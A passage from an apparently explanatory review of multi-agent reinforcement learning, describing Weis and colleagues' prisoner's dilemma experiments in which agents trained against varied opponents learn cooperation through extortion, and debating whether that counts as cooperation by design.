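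Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy. That strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues tested two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic. The other trained a network to predict how a game would continue, then favoured moves with better predicted results.

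With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They defected if they trained only against another learner. They also defected with the full mix of opponents if Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing. The learners therefore cooperated only when they trained against varied opponents and had to work out each opponent's strategy from its behaviour.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three stages:

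- An agent trained against random strategies learns to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it.
- Another learner can exploit that flexibility by making cooperation the adaptable agent's best response while defecting some of the time itself. This is called extortion. In one experiment, an A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round this way. Mutual cooperation paid 1 each, so by the game's payoffs its opponent can't have earned more than 0.5.
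- When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training then reinforces the more cooperative behaviour.

The last stage is less reliable for A2C. When Weis and colleagues paired A2C agents that had already learned to extort, in an experiment with only five seeds, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back to mutual defection. A2C agents trained on the full mix from the start did cooperate across ten seeds.

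These partners varied much more than the shuffled ones that lowered prices in Arslan and colleagues' work. The agents also differed in memory. A Q-table that records at most the last prices can't distinguish between partners, so it has to learn a response to all of them together. Weis and colleagues' agents could remember a whole game and adjust to their current partner.

It is debatable whether varied training partners count as designing for cooperation. The A2C agents meet this reference's definition of independent learners, because each maximized only its own reward and learned only from its own games. The random opponents didn't particularly reward cooperation either. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, a player benefits from cooperating only if its opponent's probability of cooperating is more than one half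 higher after the player cooperates than after it defects. One in eight random opponents that react only to the agent's last move meet this condition.

Weis and colleagues chose the mix of opponents because they expected it to lead to cooperation, and agents trained in the usual way on the same game defected. The result is best counted as an exception for independent learning, but not as cooperation that arose without design. The setup would be less artificial if the agents had met a similar variety of partners in ordinary use. Researchers could test whether the cooperation is stable by freezing one of the trained agents and training a new selfish learner against it.
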